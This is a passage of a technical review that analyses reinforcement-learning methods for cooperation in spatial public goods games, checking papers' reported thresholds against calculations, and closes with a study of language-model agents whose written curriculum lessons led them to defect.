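Reciprocity would therefore help to explain why PPO-ACT succeeds more often at r = 4.8 than at r = 4. It has more trouble explaining the results at r = 3, where 31 of 50 populations also ended in full cooperation. If each of four neighbours retaliates with probability 0.43, one accidental defection causes about 1.7 more in the next round, and defection keeps spreading. This happens at any probability above 0.25. If retaliation lasts one round, the probability needed to deter defection rises above 0.25 when r falls below about 3.6. At those values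 of r, a response strong enough to deter a defector would also make accidental defections spread. Defection that spread for many rounds would hurt the first defector more, so a weaker response might be enough to deter it, but everyone else would be hurt as well.

The first round after each reset provides more direct evidence, because agents then met many defectors. After the half-and-half reset, at most 8% of the defectors with four defecting neighbours defected again.

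This does not completely rule out reciprocity in that network. The response that would deter a defector comes from a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting one. On the half-and-half grid, only the two rows of cooperators along the borders have such neighbours, and they make up 400 agents, or 1% of the population. In the first round, 3.7% of all agents defected, so all 400 could have been among the defectors.

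The random reset fills most of this gap, although with a different network. It puts about 5,000 cooperators beside exactly one defecting neighbour, and all of them cooperated in the next round, as did cooperators with two, three and four defecting neighbours. That network therefore did not retaliate when half of the population was cooperating. It could still retaliate when nearly everyone cooperates, because the overall cooperation rate is one of its inputs, but there is no sign of this in the published results.

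Agents might also learn to retaliate later in phase 2, but they would have little opportunity because a population in which everyone cooperates has almost no defectors to respond to. Retaliating would also have to earn more than forgiving, and the network would have to learn this from a few scattered cases. Agents trained with a wider variety of partners regularly meet defectors, so they have more opportunity to learn reciprocity.

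Yang and colleagues found that changing the discount factor γ in phase 2 moved the r needed for full cooperation. This is weaker evidence that the agents look ahead than it might seem, because raising γ from 0.96 to 0.99 barely lowers the required retaliation probability at r = 4, from 0.163 to 0.158. Changing γ does, however, have a large effect on what the critic should predict.

### Whether phase 1 is a coin toss

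In *TUC-PPO*, Yang and colleagues found that plain PPO reached full cooperation in only about half of its runs at r = 5. Phase 1 of PPO-ACT might likewise leave some networks cooperating and others defecting, and phase 2 might only preserve that outcome. The success rates of 62% at r = 3 and 78% at r = 4 would fit this explanation reasonably well.

The results at higher r suggest that phase 1 did not cause most of the 11 failures at r = 4. Yang and colleagues report full cooperation in PPO-ACT from r = 4.9 upwards. If phase 1 had caused all 11 failures, about 22% of networks would enter phase 2 already defecting, and at r = 4.9 the payoffs would keep them defecting, as they do in plain PPO. The chance of 50 successful runs in a row would then be about four in a million. Even if only 6% of networks left phase 1 defecting, the chance of at least one failure in 50 runs would be about 95%.

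Most failures at r = 4 therefore probably happened in phase 2, in networks that had learned to cooperate. This inference assumes that each run trained its own network in phase 1 and that the settings were the same for every value of r. If all 50 runs at one value of r had started from a single phase 1 network, their results would be much weaker evidence of how reliable phase 1 is.

Chance in phase 1 may decide how consistently a network cooperates. One illustrated network reached full cooperation about halfway through, while the network in the half-and-half run had not learned unconditional cooperation after 1,000 rounds. Some networks might leave phase 1 at p = 0.999 and others at 0.9999. Starting from 0.999, the simple learner's cooperation would last about 10,000 rounds at r = 4.9, which is longer than phase 2, but only about 1,000 rounds at r = 4. Starting from 0.9999, it would outlast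 phase 2 at both values. A nearly fixed policy combined with chance in phase 1 would then explain why some networks succeed and others fail at the same r, but not why the success rate is lower at r = 3.2 than at r = 3.

It is still odd that phase 1 works so reliably. For a policy that ignores its situation, the payoffs at r = 5 favour neither cooperation nor defection, and the entropy bonus pulls p back towards one half. The learning rate, ten times higher in phase 1 than in *TUC-PPO*, may be part of the explanation, but a higher rate should make the policy drift faster in both directions. Something else may favour cooperation in phase 1, and the critic is the obvious candidate.

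### What the critic carries over

When everyone cooperates in phase 1, with r = 5 and γ = 0.99, each agent earns 20 units a round, for a discounted total of 20/0.01 = 2,000. In phase 2, with r = 4 and γ = 0.96, full cooperation earns each agent 15 units a round, for a total of 15/0.04 = 375. A critic that had learned phase 1 perfectly would therefore start phase 2 predicting more than five times the correct value.

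If the critic predicts the same value V before and after a round, the error that PPO learns from is

ψ = reward − (1 − γ) × V

With V = 2,000 and γ = 0.96, the error is 15 − 80 = −65 for a cooperator and 16 − 80 = −64 for a lone defector. Both actions look far worse than predicted, mostly because γ changed. If γ were still 0.99, the errors would be −5 and −4.

High predictions of this kind do not protect cooperation. As long as defectors appear about as often as the policy predicts, the shared shortfall cancels out of the update, and only the one-unit advantage of defecting remains. But the shortfall makes the update noisier. At p = 0.999, a round with 34 defectors instead of the expected 40 pushes the policy towards defection about ten times as hard as the payoffs do, and a round with 46 pushes it almost as hard towards cooperation. If nobody defects, the update includes only cooperators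 whose results fell below the prediction, so PPO makes cooperation less likely.

A critic whose predictions are too low has the opposite effect in rounds without defectors, because cooperation then looks better than expected. The predictions could be too low if 1,000 rounds were not enough for them to reach 2,000. Full cooperation is worth 10/0.04 = 250 at r = 3 and 375 at r = 4, so a prediction between those values would make cooperating look worse than expected at r = 3 and better than expected at r = 4. That might explain why one illustrated run stayed cooperative and the other collapsed, although the critic's prediction would have to have been in this fairly narrow range at the end of phase 1.

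Many PPO programs normalise the advantages before each update by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Yang and colleagues do not mention this step in *PPO-ACT* or *TUC-PPO*. Normalising would remove the shared shortfall but magnify the remaining differences. At p = 0.999 and r = 4, a rare defector's advantage would become about +32, compared with −0.03 for a cooperator, and the push towards defection would be about 30 times stronger. A nearly fixed policy would then be much easier to change, so the code needs checking for this step before anyone relies on the calculation for the simple learner.

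The critic could actively favour cooperation if it predicted a higher return for agents that had just cooperated than for agents that had just defected. An agent's last action is part of its next situation, so this difference would count in favour of cooperating. At r = 4, a difference of 1/0.96, or 1.04 units, would cancel the advantage of defecting. A very small prediction error would be enough, since 1.04 units is 0.3% of a prediction of 375 and 0.05% of a prediction of 2,000.

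Such an error could easily arise in phase 1. Agents earn more in rounds when many others cooperate, and in those rounds they are also more likely to have just cooperated themselves. A critic that has not fully separated these two facts will credit an agent's own cooperation with some of the payoff that came from others' contributions. Later, when almost nobody defects, the critic has hardly any data to correct its prediction for defectors. The critic could also err in the other direction, but each new defector would provide data that helps correct that error. If the agents did reciprocate, the critic would be right to predict lower earnings for defectors, because they would earn less in later rounds.

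The policy and the critic share their first two layers, so training the critic also changes the policy. A prediction error of 65 produces a much larger gradient in those layers than a one-unit difference between actions, and this could shift the policy toward cooperation or away from it. Yang and colleagues varied the weight on the critic's error, but their tests do not isolate this effect, because cooperation became harder to reach whether they raised the weight or lowered it.

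### Experiments that would decide

The easiest test is to read the cooperation probabilities directly from the policy. If PPO-ACT uses the same inputs as *TUC-PPO*, an agent can be in only ten situations at any given overall cooperation rate, so 101 rates from 0% to 100% give 1,010 probabilities for each saved network. These provide a direct measure of reciprocity, which is how much less likely a cooperator is to cooperate when three of its neighbours cooperate instead of all four. At r = 4 and with nearly everyone cooperating, this difference must exceed 0.16 for one round of retaliation to deter defection. The critic's output for the same inputs would show whether its predictions are too high and whether they are higher for agents that have just cooperated.

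Researchers could test how the population responds to persistent exploitation by placing 400 permanent defectors on the grid, far enough apart that no two share a group. If the other agents always cooperate, each defector earns 16 units a round at r = 4. If its neighbours retaliate by defecting with probability q, it earns 16 − 6.4q on average, which is less than a cooperator's usual 15 once q exceeds about 0.16.

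The planted defectors' results can be left out of the training data to show how the existing policy responds. Including them instead gives the network ten times as many examples of defection as a policy with p = 0.999 would produce by itself, so cooperation should collapse if it has lasted only because defection is so rare.

| Test at r = 4 | Result if the policy is nearly fixed | Result if agents reciprocate |
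|---|---|---|
| Replace one cooperating neighbour with a defector | p hardly changes | p falls by more than 0.16 |
| Plant defectors, leave them out of training | they keep earning about 16 | they earn less than 15 |
| Plant defectors, include them in training | defection spreads | cooperation can survive |
| Raise exploration late in phase 2 | defection spreads | cooperation survives if retaliation stays below 0.25 |
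| Train much longer at a constant learning rate | cooperation eventually fails | cooperation can last |

The last two tests need a different learning-rate schedule. By round 5,000 the rate has fallen to a sixteenth of its value at the start of phase 2, so a population might stay cooperative after a burst of exploration only because it learns so slowly. Raising only the learning rate in some runs, only exploration in others, and both in a third set would separate the two effects. Extending the original schedule would show almost nothing, because all the rounds after round 10,000 would together add no more learning than about four rounds at the starting rate.

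Researchers could measure the role of chance in phase 1 by saving 50 networks at round 1,000 and continuing each one several times at r = 3, 3.2, 4 and 4.9. If the same networks failed every time at a given r, phase 1 would have determined the outcome. If a single network succeeded in some runs and failed in others at the same r, the randomness would come from phase 2. The experiment would also show whether the odd reversal between r = 3 and r = 3.2 is more than sampling noise.

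Changing r in phase 1 would also test the explanations. At r = 6, contributing is the selfish choice, so 1,000 rounds should produce a more consistently cooperative policy than at r = 5, and agents would have no reason to learn retaliation. If these networks then keep cooperating longer at r = 4 than those trained at r = 5, and if networks that start with a higher p cooperate for longer, reciprocity is not needed to explain why cooperation survives.

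## Changing the reward so that cooperation pays

PPO-ACT changes the order of training but not the payoffs of the harder game, so at r = 4 an agent still loses one unit whenever it contributes. Four other methods from 2025 and 2026 change the reward instead. MAPPO-LCR rewards agents for cooperation in their own group, LMFPPO-UBP penalizes defectors, TUC-PPO adds a team reward that only cooperators receive, and GRPO-GCC raises cooperators' payoffs by a percentage. With each method, populations cooperate at values of r where plain PPO agents all defect. The lowest r at which they cooperate depends mainly on what the new reward adds to an agent's own return.

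### Which added rewards leave a game unchanged

Reward shaping means adding terms to a learner's reward, mostly to speed up learning, for example by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the best policy stays the same if the designer gives each situation a number, its potential, and rewards the learner for the change in potential from one situation to the next. Any other addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task, and Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such additions. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the result to games with several players, where potential-based rewards leave the Nash equilibria unchanged.

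An agent would have to give back any safe bonus for cooperating on the grid. Suppose its potential is 3 if it has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. With γ = 0.99, cooperating adds 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 to its reward now. In the next round it gives back 3, which is also worth 2.97 after discounting, so the two cancel. At r = 4 the agent would still lose 1 by contributing.

None of the four methods requires agents to return the extra reward they receive. The methods change which action earns more, and so change the equilibria of the game the agents learn to play.

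### Paying for cooperation in the group

In MAPPO-LCR, Yang and colleagues add a "local cooperation reward" to the payoff:

reward = payoff + ζ × (cooperators in the agent's own group) / 4

The count includes the agent itself, so at the default ζ = 3 the bonus ranges from 0 to 3.75. An agent that switches from defecting to cooperating raises the count by one and earns an extra ζ/4. Its own return becomes

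r − 5 + ζ/4

With ζ = 3, this is zero at r = 4.25.

Yang and colleagues ran 50 populations at each value of r. All of them defected at r = 4.3 and below, and all cooperated at r = 4.4 and above. The formula's threshold is slightly too low, because it gives cooperating a 0.05 advantage over defecting at r = 4.3. The code may explain the difference, since the payoffs printed in *PPO-ACT* match a program that counts each agent's own group twice. If MAPPO-LCR uses the same code, the own return is 1.2 × (r − 5) + 0.75, which is zero at r = 4.375, between 4.3 and 4.4.

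Most of the bonus has no effect on the choice between the two actions, because an agent receives ζ/4 for each cooperating neighbour whether it cooperates or defects. A flat reward of 0.75 for each decision to cooperate should therefore produce the same threshold. Yang and colleagues think the bonus works by aligning policies with cooperative neighbourhoods, and replacing it with the flat reward would be a simple test of this. The sharp transition already counts against their explanation, because if the neighbours mattered, we would expect some values of r at which some populations cooperate and others defect.

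The researchers tried values of ζ from 0.5 to 10 and found that larger bonuses let cooperation begin at lower r. The threshold given by the formula falls from 4.875 to 2.5 over this range. They chose ζ = 3 because a much larger bonus would overwhelm the game's payoffs.

They also write that the bonus works "without altering the original game structure". The bonus leaves the payoffs unchanged, but the agents learn from the payoffs plus the bonus. At r = 4.4, an agent's own return from contributing, including the bonus, is +0.15. This is the same as in the game without the bonus at r = 5.15, where contributing is the selfish choice.

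### Fining defectors beside cooperators

LMFPPO-UBP leaves cooperators' rewards as they are and takes something away from defectors. A defector with n cooperating neighbours receives

reward = payoff − p × n

where p is the size of the fine per neighbour. By cooperating, an agent avoids the fine, so its own return is

r − 5 + pn

The fine depends on what the neighbours do, so the game has a tipping point of the kind Hauert and McAvoy describe. With p = 0.5 and r = 4, an agent that contributes loses 1 if all its neighbours defect, breaks even if two cooperate and gains 1 if four cooperate.

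An untrained network cooperates about half the time, so agents begin with about two cooperating neighbours on average. If contributing earns a higher reward than defecting at that point, agents learn to cooperate more, and the remaining defectors pay higher fines. Otherwise, cooperation and fines both fall. The threshold is r = 5 − 2p, or 4.0 for p = 0.5.

The 50-run results in *LMFPPO-UBP* are consistent with a tipping point. The confidence intervals correspond to 1 cooperative population out of 50 at r = 4.0, 12 at 4.1, 29 at 4.2, 47 at 4.3 and all 50 from 4.4 upward. Half the populations would be cooperative at an r just below 4.2, somewhat above the calculated threshold of 4.0. Counting an agent's own group twice would again improve the match, since it raises the calculated threshold to 4.17.

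One illustrated run also suggests this. At r = 4.0, starting from an all-defector grid, cooperation rose to about 55% and then collapsed within 100 rounds. At 55%, an agent has 2.2 cooperating neighbours on average and should gain 0.1 by contributing under the standard payoffs. If the program counts the agent's own group twice, the agent loses 0.1 instead.

The study also varied the fine. This table compares the thresholds it reports with the calculated ones, assuming that half of the agents cooperate at the start.

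| Fine p | Calculated threshold | If the agent's own group counts twice | Reported threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 4.83 | 4.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.50 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.17 | 4.3 |
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 3.83 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.50 | 3.6 |
| 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.17 | irregular |

At p = 1.1, the population cooperated fully at r = 3.0, defected fully at r = 3.1 and cooperated again at higher values of r. *LMFPPO-UBP* attributes this to excessive punishment, which it says distorts the payoffs and traps the agents in a local optimum. But raising the fine or r never makes defecting more attractive under this rule.

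Chance is a simpler explanation. The dividing line depends on how many agents cooperate at the start. If an untrained network happens to cooperate 55% of the time instead of 50%, the line moves down by 0.02 when p = 0.1, but by 0.22 when p = 1.1. With a large fine, small differences between untrained networks can therefore matter more than a step of 0.1 in r, so one population can succeed at r = 3.0 while another fails at r = 3.1. Repeating the runs at p = 1.1 many times would show whether the success rate really dips at r = 3.1.

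According to the same paper, cooperation spreads from the lower half of the grid because defectors at the border pay the highest fines. But when p = 0.5, a defector on a straight border pays only 0.5, because it has one cooperating neighbour, while a defector surrounded by cooperators pays 2. The border also dissolves within a few rounds because all the agents use the same network, so it can have little effect on what they learn later.

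### A team reward for cooperators only

In TUC-PPO (team utility-constrained PPO), Yang and colleagues mix each agent's payoff with a second reward:

reward = (1 − w) × payoff + w × team reward

The team reward is r(n + 1)/5 − 1 for a cooperator with n cooperating neighbours and zero for a defector. For a cooperator, this is its own payoff from the group centred on itself, and it includes nothing that the rest of the team earns. The team reward thus credits cooperators with this payoff a second time, but not defectors, who draw on the same pool.

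The weight w comes from a function σ of the ratio of past team rewards to past payoffs, but the paper does not define σ at this point. If σ is the usual logistic function, w stays between about 0.49 and 0.55. Elsewhere in the paper, σ is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged, which would make w at most 0.2. Contributing would then not raise a player's reward when r is below 4.2, even with four cooperating neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with the results.

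An agent's own return is

(1 − w)(r − 5) + w[r(n + 1)/5 − 1]

At w = 0.5, contributing leaves an agent's reward unchanged when r = 30/(n + 6), where n is the number of cooperating neighbours. For contributing to increase the reward, r must exceed 5 for an agent with no cooperating neighbours, 3.75 for one with two, and 3 for one with four. This again creates a tipping point, and each of the 50 populations at each r ended in either full cooperation or full defection. The counts below are derived from the published confidence intervals.

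| r | Cooperating neighbours needed for contributing to pay | Cooperative runs out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3.7 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 3.3 | 3.1 | 6 |
| 3.4 | 2.8 | 29 |
| 3.5 | 2.6 | 43 |
| 3.6 | 2.3 | 49 |
| 3.7 | 2.1 | 50 |

TUC-PPO is thus reliable from r = 3.7, close to the calculated threshold of 3.75. Below that, it does better than the formula predicts. At r = 3.4, an agent needs nearly three cooperating neighbours and has about two when the networks are untrained, yet more than half of the populations ended up cooperating. The networks may have learned to cooperate mainly beside other cooperators, where contributing is rewarded first, and cooperation may have spread from there. The program may also differ from the printed formulas. Counting an agent's own group twice would not explain the result, though, because it raises the calculated threshold to 3.89.

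Yang and colleagues compare TUC-PPO with other methods using an unusually favourable run. At r = 3.3, that run reaches full cooperation within 20 rounds, and they state that all agents cooperate from r = 3.3 upwards. But in the repeated runs at r = 3.3, 44 of 50 populations defected.

### A constraint that cannot steer

Yang and colleagues credit these results to the "constraint" in the method's name, which requires the average team reward to be at least 0.5. They add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

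penalty = η × max(0, 0.5 − average team reward)

The multiplier η grows while the population misses the target. This is a standard idea in constrained optimisation, and the paper's general statement of the problem is sound. The last step is flawed, because the program replaces the expected team reward with the average of the rewards it has just recorded.

A training program adjusts a network by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the total. The recorded rewards come from actions the agents have already taken, so changing the weights now does not affect them. The penalty therefore has a gradient of zero, and adding it to the total does not affect how the program adjusts the weights.

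The main term of PPO avoids this problem because it multiplies each advantage by the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which does depend on the network's weights. For the constraint to work, η would have to affect the advantages, for instance by increasing the weight on the team reward, but in the printed formulas the advantages depend on w and not on η. The policy would therefore not respond to η during full defection, even though η would grow by 0.5% per round, or almost 150-fold in 1,000 rounds.

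The failed runs are consistent with this. At r = 3.0, TUC-PPO populations settle on full defection, where the average team reward is zero and the constraint is violated in every round. The cooperation at higher r probably comes from the team reward alone. Repeating the 50 runs without the penalty would show whether it does, and whether the program does something that the formulas leave out.

### A bonus that vanishes at full cooperation

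GRPO-GCC builds on GRPO, the method without a critic that scores an agent's candidate actions against their average. GRPO also penalizes the new policy for moving far from a reference copy. The program replaces that copy after every round, so the penalty slows the policy's change but doesn't keep it near its starting point.

To this method Yang and colleagues add a "global cooperation constraint", which is really a bonus. If a share g of the population cooperates, each cooperator receives

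reward = payoff × [1 + ρ × g(1 − g)]

and defectors receive their ordinary payoff. (Here ρ is the strength of the bonus, not the weight on entropy.) One agent among 40,000 hardly affects g, so its own return is

r − 5 + ρ × g(1 − g) × (its payoff as a cooperator)

The factor g(1 − g) is largest, at 0.25, when half of the agents cooperate. It is zero when all of them do, and an agent's own return is then r − 5, as in the plain game. Full cooperation therefore cannot be an equilibrium when r is below 5. As the last defectors switch to cooperating, the bonus shrinks until defecting again brings the higher reward.

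If cooperators are spread at random, a cooperator earns r(1 + 4g) − 5 on average. With half of the population cooperating and ρ = 1, contributing starts to pay at r = 3.57. Above that value, cooperation should rise until the bonus exactly covers what an agent loses by contributing. The resulting levels are very close to those in the illustrated runs:

| r | Calculated cooperation | Reported cooperation |
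|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.6 | 85% | about 85% |
| 4.0 | 92% | above 90% |
| 4.6 | 98% | about 98% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

Counting an agent's own group twice would not change these figures, because it multiplies the payoffs of both cooperators and defectors by 1.2. Yang and colleagues correctly conclude that the payoffs, not random fluctuations, keep cooperation below 100%.

Their repeated runs are harder to interpret because the text and the table disagree. The text reports average cooperation above 85% with little variation from r = 4.0, while the table's 50-run confidence intervals are 5–22% at r = 3.6, 41–67% at r = 4.0 and 95–100% at r = 4.6. Both could be right only if cooperation had collapsed in many populations, but that would contradict the text's report of little variation. Such collapses are possible in principle, since at r = 3.6 contributing is advantageous only while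 at least 49% of agents cooperate, and an untrained network starts very close to that level. But the table also conflicts with the text on plain GRPO, so the text and the illustrated runs are probably more reliable.

The bonus may also explain why defectors formed clusters at r = 3.6. It is a percentage of the payoff, so cooperators with many cooperating neighbours gain more from it. When 85% of the population cooperates, an agent gains about 0.09 by contributing if four of its neighbours cooperate, but loses about 0.09 if only three do. If neighbours tend to repeat their last actions, a network can learn to cooperate among cooperators and defect beside defectors, and each response makes the other more worthwhile.

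Yang and colleagues write that the mechanism prevents both universal defection and unconditional cooperation. Below r = 5, it does prevent universal cooperation from lasting. It does not protect against universal defection, because the bonus is zero in that state, as it is under universal cooperation. An isolated cooperator has a negative payoff below r = 5, so any percentage bonus would only increase its loss.

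### How much the agents still have to discover

The calculations differ in how well they fit, but all four methods lead to cooperation roughly where contributing begins to pay.

| Method | Calculated threshold | If the own group counts twice | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-LCR, ζ = 3 | 4.25 | 4.38 | 0 cooperative runs at r = 4.3, 50 at 4.4 |
| LMFPPO-UBP, p = 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.17 | 12 at r = 4.1, 29 at 4.2 |
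| TUC-PPO, w = 0.5 | 3.75 | 3.89 | 6 at r = 3.3, 29 at 3.4 |
| GRPO-GCC, ρ = 1 | 3.57 | 3.57 | no cooperation at r = 3.5, about 85% of agents at 3.6 |

Above the threshold, the reward in MAPPO-LCR removes the dilemma, because contributing earns each agent more whatever the others do. The agents only have to learn this, as plain PPO agents do above r = 5.

The fine and the team reward replace the agents' original problem with one of coordination. With the settings in the table, full cooperation is an equilibrium under both methods at any r above 3, and full defection is one at any r below 5. Between these values, each agent does best by doing what most of its neighbours do, so the population has to coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes. Whether it succeeds depends largely on its starting state.

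The experiments always give cooperation a favourable start. Even in the runs from all-defector grids in all four papers, the untrained network soon produces a roughly even mixture of cooperators and defectors. In TUC-PPO at r = 3.0, for example, cooperation climbed to around 50% before declining to zero.

A network that had already learned to defect would not have this advantage. Without cooperating neighbours, LMFPPO-UBP imposes no fines and GRPO-GCC gives no bonus. In TUC-PPO with w = 0.5, a lone cooperator's own return is 0.6 × (r − 5), which is negative below r = 5. Populations trained with these three methods should therefore keep defecting. Only MAPPO-LCR agents should start cooperating at r = 4.4, because their bonus doesn't depend on other agents.

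Training could also make use of the tipping point. A population trained with the fine at r = 4.5 would learn to cooperate. If r then fell to 3.5, an agent surrounded by cooperators would still gain 0.5 by contributing, so cooperation should survive even with fast learning and plenty of exploration. Cooperation under PPO-ACT is doubtful in those conditions. An untrained network starting at r = 3.5 would probably learn to defect.

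### Institutions and their costs

*LMFPPO-UBP* anticipates the objection that its agents cooperate only because the rules have changed. It calls the fine an "institutional constraint", an external rule of the game, unlike reward shaping that alters what agents want. In its account, the fine represents the social standing that defectors lose in a structured society, so nobody has to spend anything to impose it.

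This is a reasonable defence if the question is how to design rules for selfish learners. Governments change payoffs with taxes, fines and subsidies, and a simulation can show which rule produces cooperation at the lowest r, or how large a fine needs to be. The defence does not apply if the question is whether agents learn to cooperate when contributing lowers their own payoff. For a selfish learner, a fine and a change in preferences have the same effect if they alter its reward by the same amount.

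An institution also needs money to pay these bonuses. At r = 4.4, a fully cooperative MAPPO-LCR population collects a bonus of 3.75 units per agent per round, on top of a game payoff of 17. A flat payment of 0.75 should have the same effect at a fifth of the cost. GRPO-GCC is cheaper than MAPPO-LCR. At r = 4, its bonus settles at about 1 unit per cooperator, which is what each loses by contributing, while the average agent earns almost 14 from the game. An equal tax on everybody could pay for either bonus without changing anyone's incentive to contribute, but someone would have to collect it.

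Fines at least bring in revenue, although in LMFPPO-UBP it simply disappears. The revenue dries up once everyone cooperates, and a real institution would still have to watch for defectors. If cooperators had to pay k for each defecting neighbour they fined, the own return would become

r − 5 + pn − k(4 − n)

With p = 0.5, k = 0.15 and two cooperating neighbours, the threshold rises from 4.0 to 4.3.

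*Punish, but not too hard* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) uses the same grid with imitating agents, but adds cooperators who punish defectors at a cost to themselves alongside the ordinary cooperators and defectors. In each group, a defector pays a fine f multiplied by the share of the other four members who punish, and a punisher pays a cost c multiplied by the share who defect. At r = 3.8 and c = 0.1, punishers eliminate all the defectors once f exceeds about 0.33. At that threshold, a lone defector surrounded by punishers loses about 1.6 in fines over its five groups, more than the 1.2 it gains by defecting, while the twelve punishers around it lose 0.5 in total.

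Ordinary cooperators benefit from punishment without giving up any of their own payoff to punish, which makes them "second-order free-riders". When everyone interacts with everyone, these free-riders displace the punishers, and defectors then take over. On the grid, the two kinds of cooperator separate into different clusters. Each cluster competes with the defectors separately, and the punishers' clusters win. Punishers would lose this protection if the clusters didn't last.

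Helbing and colleagues also tried defectors who punish other defectors, and found that fines could be too high. At c = 0.01, ordinary defectors returned when the fine f exceeded about 2.2, and the punishers died out above 3.9. Heavy fines hurt the punishing defectors as well, until too few of them remained to protect the cooperators. This mechanism can't explain why LMFPPO-UBP fails at p = 1.1, because no agent punishes there.

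An institution that has to be funded in advance is even harder to maintain. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) models one whose supporters pay a fixed amount into a punishment fund in every group, whether or not there are defectors. A defector pays a fine if its group contains at least one supporter. Ordinary cooperators, who contribute to the public good but not to the fund, always invade the supporters' territory, however small the payment, because they save that payment even when there are no defectors.

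High fines weaken the defectors, so more ordinary cooperators survive and, unexpectedly, displace the fund's supporters. In many settings the three strategies end up in a cycle across the grid, with supporters replacing defectors, cooperators replacing supporters and defectors replacing cooperators. At r = 3.8, if the fund costs too much, its supporters die out no matter how high the fine is. Helbing and colleagues' punishers, who pay only when they meet a defector, can always win if the fine is high enough.

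LMFPPO-UBP agents do not choose whether to support the institution. If they could cooperate without funding punishment, policy-gradient learning would probably teach them to stop funding it, since funding it lowers an agent's own reward while most of the benefit goes to others. Agents also mix evenly over the grid, so those that funded punishment would have no clusters to protect them from those that didn't.

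## Other training sequences, partners and worlds

PPO-ACT trains on two payoff settings in a fixed order, and its agents stay in fixed positions and interact only with copies of themselves. Other researchers have varied the payoffs, the order of the games, the partners and the agents' world. Some of these changes led to cooperation in games where selfish learners normally defect. Others led agents to defect, or left all the agents worse off than if none had learned.

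### Payoffs that vary from game to game

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, trained ten agents on public goods games for two players. In each of 10,000 training periods, the program picks two agents and a multiplication factor f between 0.5 and 3.5, and the pair plays 200 rounds. Each player has 4 coins per round and either contributes them all or keeps them. The program multiplies the contributions by f and splits the result equally, so contributing changes a player's own payoff by 2f − 4. The game is a dilemma when f is between 1 and 2, while above 2 a player earns more by contributing.

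The agents are deep Q-networks whose only input is f, so they cannot respond to what their partner has done. Reciprocity therefore cannot explain any cooperation between them. In a second experiment, the agents receive f with a random error whose standard deviation is 2. The last column of the table gives the cooperation rate of an ideal selfish agent under the same error.

| f | Own return | Cooperation, f known | Cooperation, f uncertain | Ideal selfish agent, f uncertain |
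|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | 0% | 9% | 23% |
| 1.0 | −2 | 2% | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 78% | 16% | 40% |
| 3.5 | +3 | 98% | 40% | 77% |

When the networks know f, they cooperate 78% of the time at f = 1.5, although each contribution loses them a coin. Tabular Q-learners defect at this value. Orzan and colleagues suggest that cooperation spills over from games with f above 2, which make up half the range, while games with f below 1 make up only a sixth. What a network learns at f = 2.5 also affects what it does at f = 1.5. Its estimates are also imprecise, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the long-run values can be a hundred times as large as a single payoff, and a small error can hide a one-coin loss. The comparison with the tabular learners is imperfect, however, because they trained on only the four values of f in the table, three of which favour defection.

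Uncertainty removes most of this cooperation, even at f = 3.5, where contributing earns a player 3 coins. Part of the drop is unavoidable. Since f averages 2 over the range, a selfish agent does best to contribute whenever it observes a value above 2, and the error often puts the observed value on the wrong side of 2. But the trained agents contributed only about half as often as they would have under this rule, so uncertainty made them defect more than was in their own interest.

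Under uncertainty, a reputation system that marks agents as good if they cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones raised cooperation to 33% at f = 1.5 and 65% at f = 3.5. Adding a reward equal to the payoff an agent would get against a copy of itself raised cooperation more, to 45% and 78% without reputation and to 49% and 83% with it. This reward has a weight of 90%, so it largely replaces the game's payoffs.

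### A sequence of games that taught defection

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested a curriculum on four language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. The curriculum was meant to prepare them for a ten-round public goods game with punishment. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it among the four players, so a contributor got back 0.4 of each token contributed, the same share as on the grid at r = 2. Players could then spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.

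In the full curriculum, the models played three other games before this one: a three-round prisoner's dilemma with two players, the same game with four, and a short public goods game without punishment. The models' weights never changed. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1, another language model, wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, and the program added it to the players' instructions for the next games. Each version ran about 30 times.

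| Preparation for the target game | Average payoff | Compared with no preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 211.7 | |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 | −6.0% |
| Same games in random order | 182.0 | −14.0% |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 | −27.4% |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 | +18.6% |

The 27.4% loss is calculated correctly, but a lack of contributions cannot explain it. Under full defection with no punishment, players earn 200 tokens each over ten rounds, and any contribution raises the group's average. After the curriculum, players averaged 153.6 tokens, so punishment cost them at least 46.4 tokens each on average. Every token spent on punishment costs the group four, so players spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on punishing one another.

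The published examples of lessons show how the pessimism built up. In the two-player game, both models cooperated until the last round and then defected. The lesson for later players was either to cooperate unconditionally or to defect from the start. The four-player game also began with full cooperation but broke down in round three, and its lesson was that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". The lesson from the public goods game was that immediate defection is optimal when there is no punishment. The target game was longer and did have punishment, yet one model cited the earlier lessons as its reason for defecting in the first round. When several players reason this way, contributions collapse, which appears to confirm the lesson.

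Madmoun and Lahlou found such pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from the full curriculum. With neutral lessons, such as advice to consider one's options carefully, it appeared in less than 5%. Players with neutral lessons also earned the most, so the written lessons did the damage and not the games themselves. (The study lists a cooperation rate of 0% for this group, which cannot mean that nobody contributed. To average 251.1, players must have contributed at least 8.5 of their 20 tokens per round.)

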